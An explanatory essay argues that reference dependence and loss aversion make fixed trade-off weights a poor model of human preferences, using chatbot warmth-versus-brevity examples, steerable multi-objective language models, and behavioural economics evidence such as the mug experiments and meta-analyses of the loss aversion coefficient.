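# Reference dependence and loss aversion as evidence against fixed trade-off weights

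## What are trade-off weights, and what does it mean to call them fixed?

Trade-off weights are numbers that represent how much each of several objectives counts when no option is best on all of them. Economists use them to describe consumers, engineers use them to design control systems, and AI researchers have recently built language models that let users set the weights. Weights are fixed if the same numbers describe a person's choices regardless of what the person already has, what other options are available and how the question is asked. Psychologists and economists have collected much evidence that people's trade-offs change with all three. Two of the best-known findings are reference dependence (people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting state) and loss aversion (a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size).

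### Weights, scores and exchange rates

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I have a job interview tomorrow. Any tips?" The model could write 200 words that reassure the person, acknowledge their nerves and then give advice, or it could give the same advice in 40 words. Reassurance takes up space, so warmth and brevity conflict here. The table gives each reply invented scores from 0 to 10 for warmth and brevity, followed by its total under two sets of weights.

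| Reply | Warmth | Brevity | Total with weights 0.7 (warmth) and 0.3 (brevity) | Total with weights 0.4 (warmth) and 0.6 (brevity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Short | 4 | 9 | 5.5 | 7.0 |

The pair (0.7, 0.3) is a weight vector, a list of non-negative numbers, one for each objective, that sum to one. The totals come from the linear weighted sum, which multiplies an option's score on each objective by that objective's weight and adds the results. The long reply's total is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. A person with these weights prefers the long reply, while a person with weights (0.4, 0.6) prefers the short one.

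The weights also determine an exchange rate, which is how much of one attribute a person will give up for one more unit of another. Gaining a point of warmth adds 0.7 to the total and losing a point of brevity subtracts 0.3, so the person breaks even by giving up 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, points of brevity for each point of warmth. Moving from the short reply to the long one loses six points of brevity and gains four points of warmth, or 1.5 points of brevity per point of warmth. This is less than 2.3, so the person should choose the long reply. Someone with weights (0.6, 0.4) has an exchange rate of exactly 1.5 and would be indifferent between the two replies.

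*Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992) describes a buyer choosing between a $1,000 computer and a $1,200 computer with 320K more memory. The buyer has to decide whether the extra memory is worth $200. If the buyer's exchange rate between money and memory is fixed, that one rate determines this choice and every similar one.

A weight has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines each weight as how much one unit of an objective adds to the total, so if the unit changes, the weight has to change too. If the scorer had rated brevity from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, the person with weights (0.7, 0.3) would need weights of roughly (0.96, 0.04) to keep making the same choices. A user who asks for "70% warmth" without knowing the scales has therefore conveyed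 little about the trade-off they want.

People use a linear sum partly because it is convenient. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) adopts it because people can interpret the weights and because efficient methods for fitting them depend on linearity. It also borrows Ng and Russell's argument from 2000 that a designer can put any curvature into the way the attributes are measured and keep the sum linear. For some problems, the linear form is also the right one. Hayes and colleagues give the example of goods traded on an open market, where the weights are prices.

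### How a steerable model uses a weight vector

A steerable model is an AI model whose behaviour a user can adjust at the time of use, here by setting weights. Its builders need to score replies automatically, usually with a separate reward model for each objective. A reward model is a network that takes a reply and returns a number for, say, its helpfulness. The builders can then pick a weight vector, add up the weighted rewards and train the chatbot to raise the total. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) defines this training target as the weighted sum of the average rewards minus a penalty for departing from a reference model. The difficulty is that every new weight vector requires another training run.

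Two earlier methods avoided this by training one specialised model per objective and combining the models on request. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, averaged the models' parameters in proportion to the user's weights. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, kept the models separate and combined their predictions for each next word in the same proportions.

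Much of the newer work trains a single policy (the model's rule for producing replies) that takes the weights as an input. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put the weights into the prompt as text, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training they sample many weight vectors, reward each reply with a linear weighted sum that uses the weights in its prompt, and shift the sampling towards the vectors on which the model currently performs worst. Training took 8.95 hours of graphics-processor time, about a tenth of the time needed to train a separate model for each preference.

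In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) combine mixing with a single training run. Their method, LambdaMix, adds one adapter (a small set of extra parameters) per objective to a frozen base model. The user's weight vector sets each adapter's share of the mixture. During training, the same vector also weights the rewards, so each mixture learns from replies it produced itself. On a test of helpfulness against harmlessness, moving the weights from one end to the other changed the average helpfulness score by 1.93 points. When they varied only the reward weights in training and kept the mixture fixed, the score changed by 0.14 points.

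Changing the weights can have a strong effect. In another test, the model had to solve maths problems while following instructions about format, length or word use. As the weight on accuracy went from 0 to 1, the largest model's accuracy rose from 47% to 95%, and its compliance with the instructions fell from 98% to 75%. Across the eleven settings, the average score on each objective rose with every increase in its weight.

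Single replies are less orderly. Karouzos and Aletras show three answers to a question about manipulative marketing techniques. With all the weight on harmlessness, the model declined, and the reply scored 10.6 for harmlessness. With equal weights, it explained how sellers fake scarcity and scored 5.8. With no weight on harmlessness, it described price anchoring with an ethical caveat and scored 7.8, higher than with equal weights. So the trade-off in a reply may not match the weights the user entered, and a user who seems dissatisfied with a setting may be reacting to the model rather than to the weights.

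Fixed weights also do not guarantee a fixed exchange rate between raw rewards during training. LambdaMix compares several replies to the same prompt and divides each reward by how much it varies within that group before applying the weights. If helpfulness scores vary twice as much as harmlessness scores, a raw point of helpfulness counts half as much. Equal weights then imply an exchange rate of two points of helpfulness for one of harmlessness, and the rate will differ for the next group. Karouzos and Aletras acknowledge that training need not optimise a fixed weighted sum of the raw rewards.

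Other researchers let the weights themselves change. In *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026), the user describes objectives in plain language, such as "use concise language", and supplies starting weights. As the model writes, the method shifts weight, without retraining, from objectives that the text so far already serves well to neglected ones. A single parameter controls how far the weights may drift from the user's. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Preference Orchestrator* that users often struggle to choose weights, so they train a small network to read each prompt and propose a weight vector. These weights vary within a reply or between prompts, but there is still one correct vector for any given combination of prompt, text so far and starting weights from the user.

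### ChatGPT's Characteristics settings

The control most people have probably seen is looser. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes menus for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, each with the options More, Default and Less. OpenAI introduced them in December 2025, and Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) connects them to complaints that GPT-5 sounded less friendly than the model it replaced.

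These settings adjust style. OpenAI tells users that they "keep the same capabilities" and change the "vibe", and it does not present the menus as a weight vector. They do not work like one either, because a user can choose More on all four menus, whereas weights that sum to one cannot all increase together. Nor does OpenAI describe a trade-off between warmth and brevity. In its example, a request for job interview tips, setting warmth to Less is supposed to make the tone more neutral while keeping the reply just as long and complete. Warmth may still affect length in some conversations, but no setting requires users to specify how much brevity they would give up for more warmth.

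The choices are also relative to a default. "More" means warmer than ChatGPT's default, which depends on the model OpenAI currently supplies. A user who picked More last year and hasn't changed the setting since may be getting a different amount of warmth today. The default is a natural reference point, the state against which a person judges an outcome as a gain or a loss.

### What fixed weights imply

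Shi and colleagues state the usual modelling assumption that people differ in how they value the objectives, and that a vector therefore represents each person's preferences. Taken literally, this assumption has testable consequences.

If the weights are fixed, the exchange rate does not depend on the starting point. The long reply scores 6.5 for a person with weights (0.7, 0.3), whether that person has spent the past month reading long replies or short ones. The person should choose the long reply whichever reply is the default. The exchange rate is also the same in both directions. Someone who would give up at most 2.3 points of brevity to gain a point of warmth should accept losing a point of warmth in return for 2.3 points of brevity. Loss aversion would break this equality, because whichever attribute the person gives up would count for more.

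The rate should not depend on the other options either. If we add a third reply that is a little colder and a little longer than the short one, with scores of 3 for warmth and 8 for brevity, its total is 4.5, so it loses, and the other two totals don't change. Economists call this condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the preference between two options does not depend on which other options are present. According to *Context-Dependent Preferences*, it is essentially equivalent to assuming that a person has a complete ranking of all the options and always takes the highest-ranked one available. The condition can therefore also hold when the ranking doesn't come from a linear sum.

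There are also several ways to elicit a person's weights, that is, to find out what they are. A designer could ask for percentages, show pairs of replies and record the choices, or use a method called matching, where the person fills in a missing value to make two options equally good. For example, if the long reply scores 8 for warmth and 3 for brevity, the designer could ask how brief a reply with a warmth of 6 would have to be to please the person just as much. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the answer should be about 7.7. If the person says 5 instead, they have traded two points of warmth for two points of brevity, which implies weights of (0.5, 0.5). In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) use the term procedure invariance for the assumption that equivalent methods yield the same order of preference. They compare this to weighing two objects, each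 with a definite mass, where different instruments should show the same one to be heavier.

Fixed weights don't require a person to want the same thing all the time. Somebody may want warmth in a condolence letter and brevity in a weather report, and a separate vector for each task would capture that. Hayes and colleagues discuss commuters who balance speed, cost and comfort differently on the day of an important meeting, and governments whose priorities change after an election. In both examples the aims have changed, and a system can switch to new weights. The difficult cases are those where the aims and the two replies stay the same, and only the default, the third option or the wording of the question differs.

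### Curved preferences and reversing preferences

Critics of weighted sums often conflate the complaint that the sum is linear with the complaint that people's preferences depend on context. The two complaints require different evidence and different remedies.

A person might value replies by multiplying their scores for warmth and brevity. A short reply with scores of 4 and 9 gets 4 × 9 = 36, and a long one with scores of 8 and 3 gets 8 × 3 = 24. This person has no single exchange rate between warmth and brevity. Near the short reply, which is already very brief, a point of warmth is worth 9/4 = 2.25 points of brevity, but near the long reply it is worth only 3/8. A linear weighted sum cannot describe these preferences, and the weights in a fitted one would change with the replies in the sample. The preferences are still stable, because the person prefers the short reply whatever the starting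 point, the other options or the way the question is asked.

A linear weighted sum can rule out the reply a person likes best. Suppose the model can write three replies, with scores for warmth and brevity of (9, 1), (1, 9) and (4, 4). A person who multiplies the two scores prefers the balanced reply, by 16 to 9. But with weights that sum to 1, the balanced reply always totals 4 and the better of the two extreme replies totals at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced one. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives this weakness as its reason for adjusting the weights during training. Choosing at random between the two extreme replies would give an average of (5, 5), but that helps little when a person reads one reply at a time. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction for medical treatment, where a patient experiences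 one outcome, not the average. Rame and colleagues prove that their mixtures can be optimal for a user if the user's reward is a linear sum of the rewards used in training.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) raises a related objection. In a weighted sum, enough of one good can always make up for a shortage of another, but some priorities don't work that way. For example, a person may refuse to accept a false statement, however much warmth they get in exchange. The paper recommends hard constraints or a strict order of priority for such cases. But this kind of refusal, too, can stay the same in every context.

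Curvature, at least, is often easy to fix. In the multiplying example, replacing each score with its logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so a linear sum with equal weights on the two logarithms ranks the three replies correctly. Ng and Russell had this fix in mind.

No such repair exists for a preference that reverses. Suppose a person keeps the short reply when it is the default and the long reply when that is the default, with a definite preference each time. A context-free utility function gives each reply a single number, however curved its formula. The first choice requires the short reply to have the higher number, but the second requires the long reply to have it, so no context-free function can fit both. The argument doesn't depend on weights or linearity, so it rules out products, logarithms and strict priorities as well as the weighted sum.

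One person's change of mind isn't enough to establish a reversal, because a lapse of attention can flip a choice between two nearly tied replies. Researchers therefore look for shifts in the same direction across many people, often by giving different groups different contexts. Simonson and Tversky tested all their hypotheses this way, in 22 experiments with 100 to 220 participants each. The context must also not give information about the options, because a user who takes a default as a hint about which reply is more useful may sensibly choose differently.

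A defender of utility functions can still treat "the long reply when I already had long replies" and "the long reply when I had short ones" as different outcomes, each with its own utility. This is logically sound, and theories of reference dependence do something similar when they make the reference point an input. But a person's preferences over replies then no longer depend only on the replies. A weight vector with one entry for warmth and one for brevity can't represent what the user had before.

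## How does a starting point change the rate at which people trade?

Theories of reference dependence grew out of research on gambling. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described offering his lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they could win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, retell the story to show what was wrong with the standard theory of the time, in which people judge a bet by the total wealth it could leave them with. Both amounts are tiny compared with a lifetime's wealth, so that theory predicts that almost everyone would accept a small bet on such good terms.

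Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory (1979) instead treats outcomes as changes from a reference point, which is often what people have now. People are loss averse around that point. Each further dollar also matters less the further the outcome is from the reference point, so going from a $10 loss to a $20 loss hurts more than going from a $110 loss to a $120 loss. Kahneman and Tversky called this diminishing sensitivity, and it applies to gains as well. Prospect theory also describes how people treat probabilities, but that part does not apply when the outcomes are certain.

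### Two exchange rates for one person

Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, extended the idea to choices without risk, such as one between two jobs or two replies. They used indifference curves, each of which joins all the combinations of two attributes that a person likes equally well. The slope of a curve is the exchange rate between the two attributes. Under a linear weighted sum, the curves are parallel straight lines whose slope is the ratio of the weights. In Tversky and Kahneman's model, the curves bend at the reference point, so the slope depends on which way the person moves from it.

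The simplest version adds up the gains and losses on each attribute. Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, write out this additive form and argue that it is what Tversky and Kahneman had in mind, although Tversky and Kahneman's published theory is more general. If we set diminishing sensitivity aside for now, gaining a unit of attribute 1 adds its weight, w₁, to the total, and losing a unit subtracts λw₁. Here λ (lambda) is the loss aversion coefficient, which is how many times as much a loss counts as a gain of the same size. Attribute 2 works the same way, with weight w₂ and the same λ.

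Suppose the person can gain one unit of attribute 1 by giving up x units of attribute 2. The gain raises value by w₁ and the loss lowers it by λw₂x. These are equal when x = w₁/(λw₂), which is the most of attribute 2 the person will give up.

Now suppose the person gives up one unit of attribute 1 in return for y units of attribute 2. The loss subtracts λw₁ from the value of the trade, and the gain adds w₂y. The person breaks even at y = λw₁/w₂ and will not accept less.

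Without loss aversion, both answers would be w₁/w₂. With it, the person asks for λ² times as much as they would give up, because λ multiplies the weight of the attribute they lose in each trade. The table shows this for a person with equal weights and a λ of 2. Its last column gives the weights an observer would infer from watching only that kind of trade and assuming a linear weighted sum.

| What the person is doing | Units of attribute 2 per unit of attribute 1 | With λ = 2 and equal weights | Weights an observer would infer |
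|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up attribute 1 to gain attribute 2 | λw₁/w₂ | 2 | 67/33 |
| Giving up attribute 2 to gain attribute 1 | w₁/(λw₂) | 0.5 | 33/67 |
| Choosing which attribute to gain | w₁/w₂ | 1 | 50/50 |
| Choosing which attribute to lose | λw₁/(λw₂) = w₁/w₂ | 1 | 50/50 |

The same person appears to care twice as much about attribute 1 as about attribute 2, or half as much, depending on where they start. They will turn down a trade in either direction at any rate between 0.5 and 2.

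The chatbot user from the previous section, with weights of 0.7 for warmth and 0.3 for brevity, preferred the long reply (8 for warmth, 3 for brevity) to the short one (4 and 9). Suppose this user has a λ of 2, so losses count double. If they are used to short replies, switching to the long one gains four points of warmth, worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8, and loses six points of brevity, worth 2 × 0.3 × 6 = 3.6, so they keep the short reply. If they are used to long replies, switching to the short one gains brevity worth 1.8 and loses warmth worth 5.6, so they keep the long reply. Doubling the weight on losses is enough to produce this reversal, which no context-free utility function can fit.

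The last two rows of the table show cases where the distortion vanishes. If the user is used to replies that score only 3 for warmth and 2 for brevity, both new replies are better on both attributes. The long one gains five points of warmth and one of brevity, for a total of 3.8, and the short one gains one and seven, for a total of 2.8. The long reply scores higher by 1.0, the same margin as under the plain weighted sum. Because there are no losses, λ doesn't apply, and the starting point cancels when we subtract one total from the other. The starting point also cancels when both options are worse than it on both attributes, because λ then multiplies every term.

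Economists have names for the four rows when attribute 1 is a good and attribute 2 is money. Willingness to accept is the lowest price at which a person would give the good up, and willingness to pay is the highest price they would pay to get it. The equivalent gain is the sum they would value as much as receiving the good, and the equivalent loss is the most money they would give up to avoid losing it. In the table, both equivalents fall between the other two measures. Munro and Sugden cite 1997 experiments by Bateman and colleagues that found this too. *Discrete Choices and the Trade-Off Between Money and Time* (De Borger and Fosgerau, 2008) uses the relationship among these four measures to test the 1991 theory on choices between money and travel time.

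### Staying with what one has

People who turn down trades in both directions should tend to keep whatever they start with. Samuelson and Zeckhauser called this status quo bias in 1988, and Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) review the early evidence in *Anomalies*. In one of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's problems, people imagined inheriting money from a great-uncle and chose among shares in a moderate-risk company, shares in a high-risk company, treasury bills and municipal bonds. Others read that the great-uncle had already put much of the money into one of the four, and that switching would cost almost nothing. Across many such problems, an option was significantly more popular when it was the status quo, and its advantage grew with the number of alternatives. However, an heir might reasonably take the great-uncle's investments as a hint about what to choose, so this design alone cannot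 separate loss aversion from deference.

A survey of Californian electricity customers compared two groups, one with much more reliable service than the other. Everyone ranked the same six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% put their current combination first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's service with a 30% cut in rates. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% put their current combination first, and only 5.8% preferred the reliable service at 30% more. If people had fixed trade-off weights, these answers would mean that the two groups valued reliability very differently, yet the groups differed little in income or electricity use. Kahneman and colleagues concede that the second group may have learned to live with power cuts.

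Knetsch removed that possibility by assigning the starting points at random, and he measured the exchange rate directly. He gave some participants five ballpoint pens and others $4.50. He then made each person a series of offers, such as a dollar for one of the pens, and drew an indifference curve between the offers they accepted and those they refused. Pens were worth more money to the people who started with them, and the average curves of the two groups crossed. The curves cannot cross if preferences are fixed, and because chance decided who started with what, a difference in taste is unlikely to explain the result.

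Loewenstein and Kahneman tested whether owning a pen makes people like pens more, which would be a change in w₁ rather than λ. In a class of 63 students, half received a pen and half a token for an unspecified gift, and everyone then ranked six possible gifts by attractiveness. The pen owners did not rank pens any higher than the others did. But when the students then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars, 56% of the owners took the pen, against 24% of the others. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that ownership mainly adds pain at giving the thing up, which is how λ works in the model.

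### Mugs, and why the gap is λ and not λ²

In one of the best-known experiments of this kind, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler first had economics students at Cornell University trade tokens with a stated cash value, and these markets behaved as textbooks predict. Then they gave a coffee mug to every other student. Because chance determined who got a mug, about half of them, or 11 of the 22, should have changed hands. Over four rounds, the students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted at least $5.25, while the median buyer offered no more than $2.25 to $2.75. The token trades had already shown that the students understood the market, and their reluctance to trade mugs did not fade with practice.

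Trade could be low because owners don't want to give up their mugs or because buyers don't want to give up their money. A second experiment, with 77 students at Simon Fraser University, separated these two explanations. Sellers received a mug and stated whether they would sell it at each price on a list from $0.25 to $9.25. Buyers stated whether they would buy one at the same prices. A third group, the choosers, had no mug and chose between a mug and the money at each price. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $3.12 for choosers and $2.87 for buyers. In a replication, the values were $7.00 for sellers and $3.50 for choosers.

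Sellers and choosers face the same decision, since each ends up with either a mug or a sum of money. But a seller who takes the money loses a mug, while a chooser who takes it only forgoes gaining one. The sellers' rate (first row of the table) and the choosers' rate (third row) differ by one factor of λ, which is 7.12/3.12, or about 2.3, and 2.0 in the replication.

The model with one λ for everything underpredicts what buyers offer. Buyers gain a mug and give up money, so they belong in the second row, and their price should be a further factor of λ below the choosers' price. With a λ of 2.3, the model predicts an offer of about $1.37, less than half of what buyers actually offered. It also implies that the ratio of selling to buying price should be λ², or more than 5, but the actual ratio was about 2.5. Kahneman and colleagues explain that people don't experience the money they spend on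 an ordinary purchase as a loss unless the price seems unusually high.

Giving each attribute its own coefficient repairs the formula, and the two rates then differ by a factor of λ₁λ₂. On the medians above, the coefficient is 2.3 for the mug and 3.12/2.87, or about 1.1, for money, which gives a product of 2.5. We should therefore expect the full λ² only where people feel the loss of either attribute equally. They may do so for warmth and brevity, or for company and free time, and money may be a poor model for either pair.

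Not every gap between buying and selling prices is a measure of λ. Kahneman and colleagues describe a survey in which shoppers looked at a fictitious insecticide priced at $10 that caused 15 injuries of each of two types per 10,000 bottles. Those without children would pay $3.78 more on average to eliminate both risks. When they were asked what discount they would need to accept one additional injury of each type per 10,000 bottles, 77% refused to buy it at any price, a result that no plausible λ produces. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people feel more responsible for a risk they agree to than for one they fail to remove.

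### The two-jobs problem

In all of these experiments, one option was to change nothing, so inertia could account for some of the results. Tversky and Kahneman devised a problem without that option. In it, your part-time training job is ending and you have to choose between two new jobs. Job A offers limited contact with other people and a 20-minute commute. Job D is moderately sociable and has a 60-minute commute.

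Tversky and Kahneman put two versions of the problem to a total of 106 people. In the first, your present job leaves you isolated for long stretches and is 10 minutes from home. In the second, it involves "much pleasant social interaction" and 80 minutes of commuting a day. Of those who started from the isolated job, 70% chose Job A, compared with 33% of those who started from the sociable one.

For someone leaving the isolated job, both A and D mean a longer commute and more company. The 40-minute difference between their commutes is then a difference between two losses, so λ multiplies it, while the difference in company is between two gains. For someone leaving the sociable job, both mean a shorter commute and less company, so λ multiplies the difference in company instead. The exchange rate between company and time therefore shifts by λ² from one version to the other, and the majority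 choice changes. We can't infer λ from the 70% and 33% without knowing how people's underlying weights were distributed. The problem is also hypothetical, but it shows that a starting point can change a trade-off even when it is no longer available.

Under diminishing sensitivity, losses matter less the further they lie from the reference point, so a person who starts at 10 minutes should be somewhat less sensitive to the difference between 20 and 60 minutes than one who starts at 20. Munro and Sugden point out that this pushes the answers in the opposite direction from the one Tversky and Kahneman found. The complete 1991 theory is therefore compatible with the result but predicts it only if loss aversion outweighs diminishing sensitivity.

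There are other reasons to doubt that this part of prospect theory, in which each further unit lost hurts less, carries over to choices without risk. If it did, people who must lose something should prefer to concentrate the loss and keep all of one good, rather than be left with a mixture. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, tested this with real consumer goods. Their participants preferred mixtures whether they were gaining or losing. When the same people chose between gambles over the same goods, they avoided risk for gains and sought it for losses, as prospect theory predicts. The results favour the simpler model with a constant λ, at least for losses. They are compatible with loss aversion, because the experiment tested the curvature of preferences and not the kink at the reference point.

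### Evidence from shops and commuting

In 1993, Hardie, Johnson and Fader tested the 1991 theory on brand choice, using supermarket scanner records of what a panel of households bought each week and the shelf prices. They assumed that shoppers compare brands with a reference point on several attributes and that falling short of it matters more than exceeding it. Their model fitted the purchases better than the standard one, both in the estimation period and in later weeks, and it showed significant loss aversion.

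But shoppers differ in how much they care about price, and that alone can look like loss aversion. People who care a lot buy cheap brands and get used to low prices, so most prices they see are above their reference point, and they react strongly. People who care little are used to high prices, see mostly prices below their reference point, and hardly react. When the two groups are pooled, shoppers seem to react more strongly to losses than to gains, even if no individual shopper does. *Looking for Loss Aversion in Scanner Panel Data* corrected for such differences in orange juice and then in 11 other product categories. Estimated loss aversion fell in every category and was often no longer significant, though it did not disappear in all of them. This objection doesn't apply to the mug experiments, because they assigned people to groups at random.

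Commuting is a real-life version of the two-jobs problem. In their conference paper *Loss aversion in the trade-off between wages and commuting distances* (2019), Dauth and Haller used administrative records with exact commuting distances to study German employees who changed jobs. These employees required 1.5 times as much extra pay for a longer commute as they gave up for a shorter one. If people also feel a pay cut as a loss, this ratio is λ² and λ is only about 1.2.

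The published article reversed the finding. In *Is there loss aversion in the trade-off between wages and commuting distances?* (2020), Dauth and Haller report that job changers valued a shorter commute at least as much as avoiding an equally longer one, and perhaps more. They conclude that their data contradict the experiments. One possible defence of loss aversion is that people who change jobs have often planned the move for months and may no longer compare the new job with the old one. To be convincing, this defence must explain what they compare it with instead.

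### Expectations as the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman left open what determines the reference point. Munro and Sugden give the example of a man who buys a newspaper every morning. If his reference point is what he owns as he walks up to the news-stand, he has no paper yet, so buying one is a gain. If it is what he is used to, going without one is a loss. These two reference points imply opposite distortions in his exchange rate between newspapers and money.

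In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2004) propose that the reference point is what a person recently expected to happen. An employee who was confident of a 10% rise may experience a 5% rise as a loss, although it leaves them better off than before. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that almost all the experimental evidence that the reference point is the status quo fits expectations equally well, since somebody who has just received a mug presumably expects to keep it. The two accounts predict different things when people expect change. If expectations set the reference point, a shopper who plans to buy something does not experience paying the expected price as a loss, but does experience a loss if they pay more or come home without the item. This is a reason to treat money spent on ordinary purchases as neutral. It less obviously explains the mug experiment, where the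 buyers had not come to class to buy a mug.

In their model, a person's utility is the sum of consumption utility, which reflects ordinary preferences and depends only on what they get, and gain-loss utility, which depends on how that compares with what they expected. Munro and Sugden describe a problem for theories that count only gains and losses. A person trades some of one good for another and gets used to the result, which becomes the new reference point. The same trade is now attractive again, and the person repeats it until the first good is gone. Adding consumption utility also makes the kink less sharp, because part of the value of each unit is the same for gains and losses. If the two kinds of utility count equally and losses count three times as much as gains in gain-loss utility, a loss counts twice as much as a gain overall.

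Suppose losses count double overall and a pair of shoes is worth $100 to a shopper. If she doesn't expect to buy them, the money is a loss and the shoes are a gain, so she will pay at most $50. If she expects to buy them, leaving without them is a loss and keeping her money is a gain, so she will pay up to $200. These limits differ by a factor of four, which is λ² as in the original model, but here the difference comes from her expectations. At any price between $50 and $200, she does whatever she expected to do. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a self-confirming plan a personal equilibrium. Shops can exploit this, because a chance of a very low price may lead her to expect to own the shoes, and she may then buy them even at a high price.

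In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin acknowledged that there was still little evidence on what determines reference points, but they cited a study of the television game show *Deal or No Deal*. Contestants on the show hold a suitcase containing an unknown prize and receive cash offers for it. Those who had just received bad news about the prize turned down better offers than others accepted, as if they were still comparing the money with what they had hoped to win.

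### Can an unseen reference point explain anything?

Expectations are harder to observe than possessions, which strengthens an old objection to reference dependence. If a user picks the long reply on Monday and the short one on Tuesday, a believer in reference dependence can suppose that the user expected a long reply on Monday and a short one on Tuesday. The theory doesn't explain these choices if its believers can do this after every choice, because they would have supposed the opposite expectations had the user chosen the other way round.

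Blow and Crawford (2026), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, prove that the objection is right about theories that leave the reference point free. They ask which sets of purchases, at given prices, a reference-dependent utility function could explain, without assuming a particular formula for it. If the data don't allow a precise prediction of the reference points, such a function can explain any purchases. Even if they do, it can explain almost any purchases unless sensitivity is constant. Under constant sensitivity, moving the reference point changes how a person ranks the options only if it changes which attributes count as gains and which as losses. The λ model has this property, which is why the starting point cancelled when both replies were better than it on both attributes.

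When both conditions are met, data can refute the theory. Researchers have met the first in several ways, such as using people's average past earnings as a stand-in for what they expected to earn, or asking them for their reference points.

Blow and Crawford also examine a restriction that earlier work assumed. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model with constant sensitivity, exchange rates must be the same when everything is a gain as when everything is a loss, and the rates in the two mixed cases must differ from that common rate by fixed proportions. The table above follows this pattern. Blow and Crawford know of no evidence for it, and they allow a separate set of preferences for each combination of gains and losses. A λ² gap is then a special case that researchers have to check rather than assume.

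Economists have tested this on New York cabdrivers, who can choose their own hours. In 1997, Camerer and colleagues found that drivers worked less on days when they earned more per hour, and proposed that drivers aim for a daily income and feel any shortfall as a loss. Farber later estimated these unobserved targets from newer data, but the estimates were unstable, which made him doubt the whole approach. In 2011, Crawford and Meng reanalysed his data and predicted the targets from drivers' own records, which made the model usable.

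Using Farber's data, Blow and Crawford estimated preferences separately for each driver. For most drivers, no fixed preferences over income and leisure could explain every choice, while reference-dependent preferences could explain nearly all of most drivers' choices. Because a more flexible theory fits any data more easily, they lowered each theory's score based on how well it would have fitted random data. After that correction, neither theory was clearly better overall. But a significant fraction of the drivers were easier to predict with reference points than without, and for those drivers an hours target mattered more than the income target that had started the debate.

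## How large and how general is loss aversion?

For decades the standard value of λ was 2.25. Tversky and Kahneman published it in 1992 as the median among 25 graduate students who answered questions about hypothetical gambles. Researchers have since made hundreds of estimates, most of them also from gambles, because a bet sets a loss directly against a gain. If someone will risk losing $10 on a coin toss only when they could win at least $20, their λ is 2. This assumes that every dollar won counts equally, that every dollar lost does too, and that the person gives the chances of winning and losing equal weight.

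### What the meta-analyses found

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts* (Walasek, Mullett and Stewart, 2018) found only 1.31 for financial lotteries. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) reported 1.49 for consumers' choices among brands, or 1.73 in a model that accounted for differences between the estimates.

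The table shows what each average λ would imply for a person who cares equally about two attributes, if that λ applied to both. The third column gives the weights an observer would infer from watching the person give up attribute 1 to gain attribute 2. The last column gives λ², the ratio between the person's two exchange rates.

| Source of the estimate | λ | Weights an observer would infer | λ² |
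|---|---|---|---|
| Walasek and colleagues, lotteries | 1.31 | 57/43 | 1.7 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, brands | 1.49 to 1.73 | 60/40 to 63/37 | 2.2 to 3.0 |
| Brown and colleagues, all fields | 1.955 | 66/34 | 3.8 |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 25 students | 2.25 | 69/31 | 5.1 |

The meta-analyses disagree partly because they pooled different kinds of evidence. Walasek and colleagues used only published experiments on gambles with both a gain and a loss, and only where they could get the raw data. That left 17 articles, and they fitted the same version of prospect theory to the data from all of them. Brown and colleagues took estimates as the articles reported them, from many different models, and included field data and television game shows. Neumann and Böckenholt found less loss aversion in studies that allowed for differences in both shoppers' tastes and their ways of deciding. Correcting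 for differences in taste also shrank the estimates from supermarket scanner data.

Estimates of loss aversion also depend on how researchers average across people. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, give the example of one person who counts losses double and another who counts gains double. Their λs are 2 and 0.5, so the mean is 1.25, even though the two are exact opposites. An earlier version of the largest meta-analysis, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), includes 85 cases in which researchers had reported both the mean and the median λ of their participants. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A mean near 2 therefore probably overstates the loss aversion of a typical person.

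Selective publication could also inflate the average, if researchers who find no loss aversion don't publish their results. In the 2021 version, Brown and colleagues estimated that λ was 0.27 lower in unpublished papers, or about 1.7, but they had only 20 such papers and the difference was not statistically significant. Among the imprecise estimates, there were many large values and few small ones, which can be a sign of selective publication. They attribute much of this asymmetry to λ having a lower limit of zero but no upper limit.

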